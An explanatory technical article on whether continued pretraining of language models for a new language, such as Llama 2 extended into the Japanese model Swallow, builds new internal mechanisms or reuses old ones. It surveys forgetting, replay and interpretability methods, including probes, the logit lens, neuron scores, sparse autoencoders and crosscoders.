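# Continued pretraining, new languages and added vocabulary: do language models build new internal mechanisms or reuse old ones?

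## What is continued pretraining, and how does it differ from ordinary fine-tuning?

Continued pretraining (CPT) is the further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on a large amount of raw text, with the same objective as its original pretraining. Developers use it to teach a model a language or specialist field that was scarce in its original training data, at a fraction of the cost of training a new model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes the aim as learning from new unlabelled text, often from a different domain, while preserving the model's broad competence in language.

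Most other ways of changing a finished model are called fine-tuning and use far less data than CPT. Researchers who have looked inside fine-tuned models have often found that they still use the base model's mechanisms, slightly adjusted. CPT is closer to a second pretraining, so it is the most likely to produce new kinds of mechanisms.

### The parts of a model, and which of them CPT changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, using a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. Llama 2, the family of models Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

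Every token has a learned vector, or list of numbers, called its input embedding. In the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), this vector has 4,096 numbers. It passes through 32 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block has 32 heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately, through a wide row of units called neurons. Each block adds its result to the vector. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the vector with that token's output embedding, a second learned vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Everything between the input and output embeddings is called the transformer body.

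During training, the loss at each position in a text is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. (Some older models instead predict masked words in the middle of a sentence.) An optimizer calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step to lower the loss. CPT repeats this procedure on different text. Most runs update all the parameters, including both sets of embeddings, the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks. *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024) lists 20 open models for European languages, 19 of which were made by training all parameters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes updating all the weights of a much larger open model, with 397 billion parameters, for work in law, tax and journalism.

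### Instruction tuning and small adapters

Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests and usually follows CPT, so one project can show how they differ. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026), in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, adapted three open models to Hebrew. Their CPT used about 130 billion tokens, three quarters Hebrew and one quarter English, and then 18 billion tokens with longer documents. Every token was a prediction target. For instruction tuning, they used 1.5 million conversations, about 2 billion tokens, and computed the loss only on the assistant's replies. They trained on the conversations ten times, which narrows the gap in tokens processed but adds no new text.

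The safety tuning of Llama 2 needed even less data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the model quickly generalised from demonstrations of safe answers, and that Meta's team stopped collecting them after a few thousand and switched to reinforcement learning. A few thousand examples more plausibly select and strengthen something the model had already learned in pretraining than build much from nothing.

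Adapters limit the number of parameters that training can change. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable parameters, 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million. Such an adapter can change the layer's output along at most 16 directions.

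The training objective, the amount of data and the number of trainable parameters can vary independently. For example, a team can run CPT through adapters, or train all parameters on a small set of instructions. When people contrast CPT with "ordinary fine-tuning", they mean CPT in its typical form, which trains all parameters on billions of tokens of raw text.

The boundary between continued pretraining and initial pretraining is no longer sharp either. Many developers now end a model's original training with a stage on selected, denser data, called mid-training. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines this stage as "capability-oriented continued pre-training".

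### A new domain, a new language, added tokens

CPT on a new domain changes the subject matter but keeps to a language the model already handles. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on a mixture dominated by code before applying reinforcement learning. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on a 9.5-billion-token corpus of German medical web text and followed each through 18 checkpoints. A judge model's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. The difference, based on only six models, falls just short of statistical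 significance (p = 0.06), but it fits the idea that learning a style of writing takes less data than learning new knowledge.

A new language changes the word forms, the grammar and often the script of the training text. The base model's original training data usually included some text in that language, because web data contains small amounts of many languages, but seldom enough for the model to use it well.

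Developers often extend the vocabulary when they add a new language, because a tokenizer fitted mostly to English breaks other languages into many pieces. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, found that only 1,569 of the 131,072 tokens in an NVIDIA model's vocabulary contained characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens, which reduced the average Hindi word from 1.95 tokens to 1.25. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the Llama 3 vocabulary grew from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens to serve about 1,500 languages. Each added token needs new input and output vectors. Developers usually start these from an average of existing vectors, and CPT then has to make them useful.

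### Swallow: a worked example

In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) built the Japanese model family Swallow from the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Many later studies of what happens inside a model during continued pretraining use Swallow.

The team first extended the vocabulary. Llama 2's tokenizer had no Japanese token longer than one character, and it split many characters into bytes. For example, 猫 ("cat") became three bytes, none of which means anything alone. The team added 11,176 Japanese tokens, for a total of 43,176, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same Japanese text by 56.2%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this added 11,176 × 4,096 × 2, or about 92 million, parameters, between 1% and 2% of the total. Swallow gained no layers, heads or neurons, so any new mechanism outside the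 vocabulary weights had to form in weights inherited from Llama 2.

Training used about 100 billion tokens in batches of roughly 4 million, or about 24,000 updates of all parameters. Japanese made up 90% of the text, nearly all from the web. The other 10% was English, half from a general web corpus and half from scientific papers.

Llama 2's own training run had 2,000 billion tokens, so measured as a whole the second run was small, a twentieth of the first. For Japanese the proportions are reversed. *Llama 2* gives the language a 0.10% share of the original corpus, or about 2 billion tokens. (The share seems to count documents and not tokens, so the figure is an estimate.)

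| | Llama 2, original run | Swallow, further run | Further run as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2,000B | about 100B | 0.05 |
| English | about 1,794B | about 10B | 0.006 |
| Japanese | about 2B | about 90B | 45 |

The 45-fold figure understates the change because Swallow's tokens are longer. Llama 2's tokenizer would have split the same text into about 205 billion tokens instead of 90 billion, roughly a hundred times the Japanese text in the original run. "Pretraining scale" is therefore a fair description of the Japanese training Swallow received, but a misleading one for the run as a whole. By the end of training, Swallow had still seen about twenty times as many English tokens as Japanese ones.

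Average scores on the Japanese tests rose by about 7 points at every model size, for instance from 39.6 to 46.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest gains were on questions that require knowledge about Japan. Scores rose fastest during the first 20 billion tokens of training and were still rising at 100 billion. To isolate the effect of the vocabulary, Fujii and colleagues also trained a version without the added tokens. That version did about equally well on most tasks and somewhat better at summarising, so the added tokens improved efficiency but had little other measurable benefit.

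A comparison with models trained from scratch bears more directly on reuse. PLaMo-13b, whose training data included 180 billion tokens of Japanese, averaged 29.2 on the same tests. Llama 2 of the same size, whose training data included only about 2 billion, scored 39.6 before continued pretraining. Much of the gap comes from one five-choice test of common sense, on which PLaMo did little better than guessing, and the models differ in other ways too. Still, Llama 2 evidently learned much of what it needed for the Japanese tests from English text.

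### Forgetting and replay

Swallow's English scores fell by 2 to 5 points, with the smallest loss in the largest model. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes parameters that older abilities depend on, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a more severe case in a speech recognition system for 28 languages. After developers trained its projector, which connects speech to a language model, on Ukrainian alone, the system's word error rate for Spanish rose from 4% to 90%.

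The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old kind of data into the new. Updates that harm the old abilities then raise the loss, so training corrects them. For *MEUSLI*, 1,000 recordings per original language were enough to bring the error rates nearly back to their original levels. A tenth of Swallow's data is English, but this only approximates replay, because Meta never released the Llama 2 corpus and the team had to use similar text. The team had also tried a half-English mixture in a short run of 20 billion tokens and found the Japanese results slightly worse. Shmidman and colleagues used a quarter English for their Hebrew models, which kept more than 98% of the base models' English performance.

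A lower score in the old language doesn't prove that CPT has destroyed the old circuits. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. At each position, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability, so it only ever lowers the score of a token that never occurs in the new data. The gradients involved are tiny, but the common optimizer Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so small, consistent gradients still produce full-sized steps. Changing the optimizer to counter this effect removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven training set-ups. A model can therefore lose English words at the output while the layers that process English remain largely intact. The damage is still hard to undo,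 as editing the displaced embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of it.

### How large runs are now

The Swallow project has roughly doubled its data with each of two later generations. tokyotech-llm's *Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B-Instruct-v0.1* (2024) lists about 200 billion tokens for the CPT of its base version. Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), which starts from OpenAI's open models of 20 and 120 billion parameters, used about 400 billion. The model card, *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1*, gives the count as 419.4 billion. Dicta-LM used 148 billion tokens for a language with much less text online.

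The training mixtures have also changed. Japanese web text makes up just under half of the GPT-OSS Swallow corpus, alongside English, mathematics, code, and conversations with written-out reasoning. OpenAI had published only the finished chat models, so the team started from those and included the conversations to preserve the models' skills. This makes it harder to isolate what a new language does to a network, because a change inside such a model could come from the reasoning data as easily as from the Japanese. The first Swallow is better suited to that question because it started from a base model and was trained on plain text.

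### Why CPT might differ from fine-tuning inside the model

The view that fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms rests partly on its small scale and partly on direct inspection of models. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a simple task in which the model is told which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence about one of the boxes. They found 72 attention heads that carry out this task in Llama-7B, which predates Llama 2. When they replaced every other head's output with its average, the model still answered correctly 66% of the time, as often as it did with all its heads intact.

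They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned descendants of Llama-7B. In a model tuned on user conversations, the heads accounted for 97% of the full model's accuracy. Two models tuned on arithmetic had become much better at the box task, getting 82% correct, and the old heads alone reached 73% and 72%. One of these models was tuned with LoRA and the other by training all parameters, so restricting training to an adapter doesn't explain the result. The old circuit had survived and improved, since in both arithmetic models it outperformed the entire base model.

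It didn't account for everything, though. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly the original 72. The base model was also already fairly good at the task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that earlier work used such tasks, or general tuning data, and so was bound to find enhancement. On tasks where fine-tuning brings a real improvement, it finds new circuits, which differ from the old ones mainly in the connections between components.

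CPT on a barely known language gives stronger reasons than ordinary fine-tuning to expect new mechanisms. The base model has less to enhance, the data is many times larger, and training can update every parameter for tens of thousands of steps, using the objective that built the original mechanisms. Added tokens introduce vectors with no previous training. There are also reasons to expect reuse. Training starts from weights that already work, so a second way of tracking boxes or adding numbers is unnecessary if the first also works for Japanese sentences. Replay penalises changes that make the model worse at English. The early jump in Swallow's scores is consistent with a model connecting new words to old abilities, although learning curves tend to flatten whether a model reuses mechanisms or builds new ones.

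We can't tell from test scores which account is right, because a model with a separate Japanese system and a model that routes Japanese through its English one could answer the same questions equally well. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found Japanese words beside English ones in Swallow's intermediate layers, where Llama 2 had shown English. That could mean that Swallow has formed new mechanisms for Japanese, or that the old ones now have Japanese words attached to them.

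## What would count as a new mechanism, and how can it be detected?

The Japanese words in Swallow's intermediate layers are consistent with two accounts partly because "mechanism" is loosely defined. Researchers usually describe a model's internals as features and circuits. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations (the vectors that pass through the layer) that represents one recognisable property of the text, such as a noun being plural. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task, such as the 72 heads that track the contents of boxes in Llama-7B. A new mechanism is a feature or circuit that affects the trained model's output and has no counterpart in the base model.

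### From reuse to novelty

Most of the possible outcomes of CPT lie between complete reuse and complete novelty. Suppose that a model learns to do the box task in Japanese:

| Outcome | What happens inside the model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same circuit, new inputs | The Japanese words for "box" and "apple" activate the same features as the English words, and the old heads do the rest | The base model's own layers can do the task once they receive suitable vectors for the Japanese words |
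| Same components, retuned | The old heads still do the task, but more accurately | The same heads carry the task in both models, and copying the trained versions into the base model brings the improvement with them |
| Old components, new connections | The old heads now also read from a head that responds to Japanese grammatical particles | Each component does the same job in both models, but cutting the connection between them harms only the trained model |
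| New features or circuits | Some component does a job that nothing in the base model did | Removing it harms the trained model, and no feature or combination of features in the base model does the same job |

The last outcome is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that the base model has no counterpart. A search can miss a counterpart if it covers the wrong layer or uses the wrong text. A base model that can barely read Japanese may still have a feature for plural nouns that activates on English sentences but not on Japanese ones, so the search has to include English text as well.

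Changes in the weights can't show whether a model has built a new mechanism, because a typical CPT run changes all the weights either way. The size of the change is also a poor guide. In a layer that uses the ReLU activation function, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, while a small change to one connection can link two parts of the model that never interacted before.

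Changes in activations aren't good evidence of a new mechanism either. If developers freeze the whole transformer body and train only the embeddings of new tokens, those tokens will produce activations the base model never had, even though the model reuses the entire body unchanged. Training can also change the direction that represents a feature, which changes the activation vectors but not their function.

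### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tests what information a layer contains. To probe for plural subjects, for example, a researcher runs several thousand sentences through the model, saves one layer's vector for each, and trains the classifier to tell plural from singular. Its accuracy on held-out sentences shows how easily it can read the property from that layer. If a probe does well on the trained model and no better than chance on the base model, CPT has made the information available. But CPT could have done this just by improving the input embeddings, while the old layers compute the property as before.

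Probes can also find information the model doesn't use. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, probed Llama and Gemma models for typological properties of languages, such as their syntax and family relationships. These properties became easier to decode in deeper layers. But when the team intervened on individual units, generation depended most on the units that stayed the same when the surface form of the text changed, and how well a unit matched the typological properties was a worse guide to its importance. Researchers therefore also need to remove the direction a probe finds and check whether the model's output suffers.

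### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector h from a middle layer, normalises it as the model would after the last layer, and multiplies it by the matrix of output embeddings U:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

The result is a list of the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. If the list contains English words while the model completes a Japanese sentence, researchers call English the model's latent language. Zhong and colleagues used this method on Swallow.

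The lens can only show tokens in the output vocabulary, so extending the vocabulary can change what it shows even if the middle layers stay the same. Llama 2 has a token for "cat" but only bytes for 猫, so a middle-layer vector for the concept of a cat can match a whole English word but no whole Japanese one. Suppose developers add a token for 猫, and the same vector gives "cat" and 猫 equal scores. Ignoring all other tokens, the lens would go from showing 100% English to showing 50% English and 50% Japanese.

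One control is to decode both models' activations with the same output embeddings, using only tokens in both vocabularies. Another is to apply the trained model's output embeddings to the base model's activations. If Japanese words appear there too, the difference between the models comes from the output embeddings rather than the layers. The version of Swallow that Fujii and colleagues trained without added tokens would avoid much of the problem, though its output embeddings have also changed. In every case, the lens misses features that don't favour any particular word, which may include much of grammar.

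### Scoring neurons by language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which several later studies have adopted. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and counted how often each neuron in the feed-forward blocks had an activation above zero. This gives an activation probability pₖ for each language k. They then divided each probability by the sum over all languages and took the entropy of the result:

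qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

A low score means that one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. For example, a neuron might be active on 30% of Japanese tokens, 1% of English tokens and 1% of French tokens. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.32, gives shares of 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The entropy of these shares is 0.061 + 0.108 + 0.108, or about 0.28 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all three languages scores ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

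Because the score depends only on the shares, a neuron with probabilities of 0.003, 0.0001 and 0.0001 also scores 0.28, although it hardly ever fires. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues require the activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this threshold is 0.515, so this neuron would be excluded. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same safeguard.

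Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. This rule makes the number of language-specific neurons useless as a measure of change. The 70-billion-parameter model has 2.29 million neurons, and the method found about 23,000 language-specific ones, which is 1% of the total. Applying the rule after CPT would yield about 23,000 again, whether or not the model had become more specialised. The activity threshold also varies from model to model. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) gives 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. A fair comparison would set the score cut-off and the activity threshold on the base model and apply them unchanged to the model after CPT.

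*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a low score doesn't guarantee that a neuron is specific to one language. In Llama 2, roughly a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were the same. So a "Japanese" neuron in a model trained further on Japanese may already have been a Chinese neuron before that training.

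A neuron that LAPE selects for a language may also be a neuron for a script. Verma and colleagues rewrote sentences from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet and computed LAPE again. The overlap between the neurons selected for the romanised text and those for the original script, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the total number of distinct neurons in the two sets, was typically below 0.3. The overlap with the neurons for English was close to zero. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap often stayed above 0.7. LAPE therefore responds strongly to the written form, which changes when developers give a language new tokens.

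LAPE neurons affect the output, at least as a group. When Tang and colleagues set the Chinese neurons in the largest Llama 2 to zero, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale. Setting random neurons to zero lowered it only to 4.18. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, instead used neurons to steer a model toward a language. They ranked neurons by how well their activity separated that language from five others, then held the 2,000 that separated it best at their typical value for the language. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, the average share of generated texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88%.

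They also tested another model, BLOOM, whose developers hadn't deliberately included any Japanese in its training data. BLOOM produced no Japanese without intervention, but 97% of its texts were Japanese when the chosen neurons were held on. A base model can evidently contain neurons that steer it towards a language it never normally writes, so finding such neurons after CPT doesn't show that CPT created them.

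### Comparing separately trained sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate these into features. It turns a layer's vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero and keeps the rest positive. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ. Each column of W_dec, called a decoder vector, is the direction of one feature.

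To look for new features, researchers can train one sparse autoencoder on the base model and another on the model after continued pretraining, run both models on the same text, and pair features whose activations correlate. This is safer than comparing decoder vectors, since continued pretraining may have rotated the feature directions. Features in the later model that have no close match in the base model may be new.

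Two SAEs trained on the same model also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, and counted a feature as shared if its vectors and its partner's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a small model, Pythia 160M, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. A study that counted every unmatched feature as new would have found about 92,000 new features in a model that hadn't changed. Matching features by correlation wouldn't remove the problem, because the unmatched features usually differed in meaning as well as direction.

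The kind of feature that fails to reappear matters as much as the number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Many responded to surface details: the word "substring" occurred in 39% of the unstable features' automatically generated descriptions, against 11% for stable features. A language with a new script and new tokens introduces many such details, so instability may well be greatest among the features that CPT studies examine for novelty.

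Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features together span much the same region of activation space in every run, but the SAEs divide that region along different axes. A feature with no match in another dictionary may therefore correspond to a combination of several features there, and a search for one-to-one matches would miss this correspondence.

Ranking candidates by importance doesn't solve this, and can make it worse. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), 47 of the 50 most important GPT-2 features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was a single direction with extremely large activations, which accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. Each SAE rebuilds this direction from a different set of features, and removing any one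 of them upsets the balance between the rest. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' result, because the affected features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAEs, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, but the rate across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

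A comparison between two models therefore needs a baseline comparison between two SAEs trained on the same model. If 60% of features have no match between the base model and the trained model, and 58% have no match between two SAEs trained on the base model, only the difference of 2 percentage points needs explaining.

Researchers can also avoid training a second dictionary from scratch. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune the base model's SAE on the changed model, so each feature can be traced back to an earlier one. The simplest option is to apply the base model's SAE to the changed model without fine-tuning it. Old features that become active on Japanese text suggest reuse. If the SAE reconstructs the activations poorly, the model may have formed something the dictionary doesn't cover, or the old features may only have rotated.

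### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, removed the matching step by training one dictionary on two models together. Their crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same piece of text and produces one list of feature strengths. Two separate decoders then rebuild the activations of each model from this list, so every feature has a decoder vector b for the base model and a decoder vector t for the trained one. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two:

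R = ‖t‖ / (‖b‖ + ‖t‖)

If both vectors are equally long, R is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the base model's vector has shrunk to nothing, R is 1 and the feature appears to exist only in the trained model. Lengths of 0.2 and 1.8, for example, give 0.9. (Some papers define the measure slightly differently, so cut-offs don't carry over from one to another.)

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that features fell clearly into three groups, those specific to the base model, those specific to the trained model and those shared by both. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious interpretation. A few thousand shared features had decoder vectors that were unrelated or even opposed in the two models. The team suspected that the trained model used these old concepts in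 a new way, which would count as retuning or new connections on the scale above.

#### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that R can be close to 1 even for a feature that the base model also has. This happens because of the penalty that the training loss uses to keep feature strengths sparse. For a feature of strength f, the penalty is f(‖b‖ + ‖t‖), and it leads to two kinds of error.

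In complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature in a weaker form. Keeping a short vector b would improve the reconstruction slightly but also add to the penalty, so training can reduce b to zero. The base model's version of the feature then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two, one for each model. The split leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged, since f‖b‖ + f‖t‖ = f(‖b‖ + ‖t‖), where f is the feature's activation and b and t are its decoder vectors in the two models. The shared feature then appears as one "new" feature and one "lost" feature, even though nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

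Their test for both errors, Latent Scaling, takes a supposedly new feature and asks how much of it the base model's activations contain. It finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits the base model's activations h:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f t − h_base‖²

The sum runs over many tokens. The same calculation for the trained model gives β_trained. A ratio β_base / β_trained near 0 supports the claim that the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the calculation separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which of the two errors has occurred. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder classified 3,176 features as chat-specific, but most failed the test.

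Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. This rule does not penalise decoder vectors for their length, and splitting a shared feature in two takes up two of the limited places in the batch instead of one. Most of the chat-specific features found with this version passed the test. They also affected the chat model's behaviour. The team fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of the chat model, then measured how far adding features restored the chat model's predictions. For the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while the other half closed only 6%.

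Even with this repair, a crosscoder can't settle the central question about CPT. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old feature that now fires in different places. If an English feature starts to respond to Japanese, its pattern of activity differs between the two models. Because the crosscoder uses one list of strengths for both models, it may list that feature as two.

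Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found a possible sign of this. In their comparisons, the base and fine-tuned models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. They reproduced this symmetry with artificial data in which both models had the same features but activated them on partly different occasions. They also explained why exclusive features tend to be vague. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so when the dictionary has limited space, an exclusive feature has to cover several unrelated things to reduce the error enough to be learned.

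#### The 2026 repairs

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. On artificial data where the exclusive features were known, their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of them than earlier designs did, but it generally also produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is the worse error. It is less suitable for showing that a mechanism is new, because a false positive could be mistaken for one. The number of exclusive features is not evidence of novelty either, since the researcher sets it in advance.

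The check they add afterwards is more useful for continued pretraining. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer a feature, and strengthen that feature in both models. If the two models then behave alike, the feature wasn't exclusive to one of them. Their method also handles models with different tokenizers, by aligning stretches of text instead of single tokens. Any comparison across a vocabulary extension needs something similar, because a word that is one token in the trained model may be five in the base model.

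Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, look for changes too small for an ordinary crosscoder to detect. They add a loss term that trains the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models' activations using only features outside a reserved shared group. The method found features that controlled the new behaviour in all ten of their narrowly fine-tuned models, compared with six for an earlier design.

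A method designed to find differences might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these features had a systematic effect. This is strong evidence that the method itself doesn't produce false positives, but it doesn't cover the most important case for continued pretraining, where the models really do differ and the question is whether the difference reflects a new mechanism or a reused one.

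Another of their experiments shows why that case is hard. They fine-tuned a model on false documents about baking, and the crosscoder isolated a feature for this training. The base model correctly disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when they added the feature's direction to its activations. The later layers of the base model could therefore already act on the direction, even if nothing in the earlier layers normally produced it. One part of a model computes a feature and another part responds to it, so training may build one and reuse the other.

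The crosscoder study closest in design to CPT compares stages of a single pretraining run. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at once and measured each feature's indirect effect, meaning how much worse the model does at choosing the correct word when the feature is set to zero. They then compared the size of this effect E between checkpoints, with a formula like the one for the decoder norm:

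relative indirect effect = |E₂| / (|E₁| + |E₂|)

In Pythia 1B, for instance, a feature for prepositions had 99% of its total effect at the last of three checkpoints. The measure shows when a feature begins to matter for a task, which the length of its decoder vector can't show. However, a feature that was present but unused earlier would get the same value as one that had just formed, so the two measures need to be read together.

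### Tracing circuits by edge attribution

Researchers use circuit discovery to study how a model's parts work together, which features alone don't show. It treats the model as a network of components, with an edge wherever one component's output can reach a later component's input. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks, which makes more than half a million possible edges. Testing each edge would take a separate run of the model, so researchers estimate the edges' effects from gradients.

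The procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail, such as "The key" and "The keys", and a score m for how strongly the model prefers the correct next word. The researcher runs both prompts and records the output of every component, a for the original prompt and a′ for the altered one. If x is the input of the receiving component, the estimated effect of an edge is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂x

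that is, the change in the signal sent along the edge, multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to that signal. The edges with the largest effects form the proposed circuit. The last step is to run the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by uninformative values, to see whether the circuit can still do the task.

This is the best method for showing that old components have new connections, and the 2025 circuit study described earlier based its claim that fine-tuning forms new circuits on differences between edges. But the cut-off between edges inside and outside the circuit is arbitrary, so an edge that ranks just below it in the base model and just above it in the trained one will look new although it has barely changed. The gradient also gives only a linear estimate, which can be far off for large changes. And a head is a large component that can take on a second function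 without any change to the list of heads in the circuit.

Comparing circuits before and after training can also mislead when the language is new. If the base model can't do the task in Japanese, for example, it has no Japanese circuit for it, so whatever the trained model uses will look new. It is more informative to compare the trained model's Japanese circuit with the base model's English circuit for the same task.

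### Swapping layers between models

Layer swapping tests whole sections of a model at once. A researcher replaces some of the trained model's layers with the base model's versions and measures performance in the target language. If performance barely drops, it doesn't depend on what CPT changed in those layers, and any essential new mechanism must be elsewhere. Putting the trained layers into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the improvement.

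A failed swap is harder to interpret, because CPT may have rotated the vectors that pass between layers. The old layers could then still do the same computation, but not on inputs in the rotated form. Inserting a linear map at each join can correct for this, like the one Jiralerspong and Bricken used to carry features between models. The map must stay simple, because a powerful one could learn to do part of the task itself. Added tokens also limit which swaps are possible, because the base model has no embeddings for them and the trained model's embeddings must be used.

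Minder and colleagues' hybrid of Gemma's base and chat models is a swap of this kind, and it shows how much a dictionary of features can leave out. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 59% of the gap between the hybrid and the chat model over full answers. Using the reconstruction error instead, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to capture, closed slightly more. A search through the features alone could therefore miss much of what training changed.

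### Controls for a claim of novelty

A convincing claim that CPT has created a new mechanism would need most of the following controls:

- **A search of the base model** in several layers, on English as well as target-language text, for combinations of features as well as single counterparts.
- **A baseline for chance:** the same analysis on two copies of the base model, repeated with different random seeds.
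- **A comparison run** with the same amount of further training on the original kind of data, since any long training run changes a model.
- **Removal from the trained model**, with a larger loss in the target language than from removing random features that are equally active.
- **Insertion into the base model**, to find out whether its later layers can already use the feature.
- **A separation of vocabulary from language**, through a run without added tokens or a test on romanised text.

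## How much of a new language can be learned while the middle of the network stays as it was?

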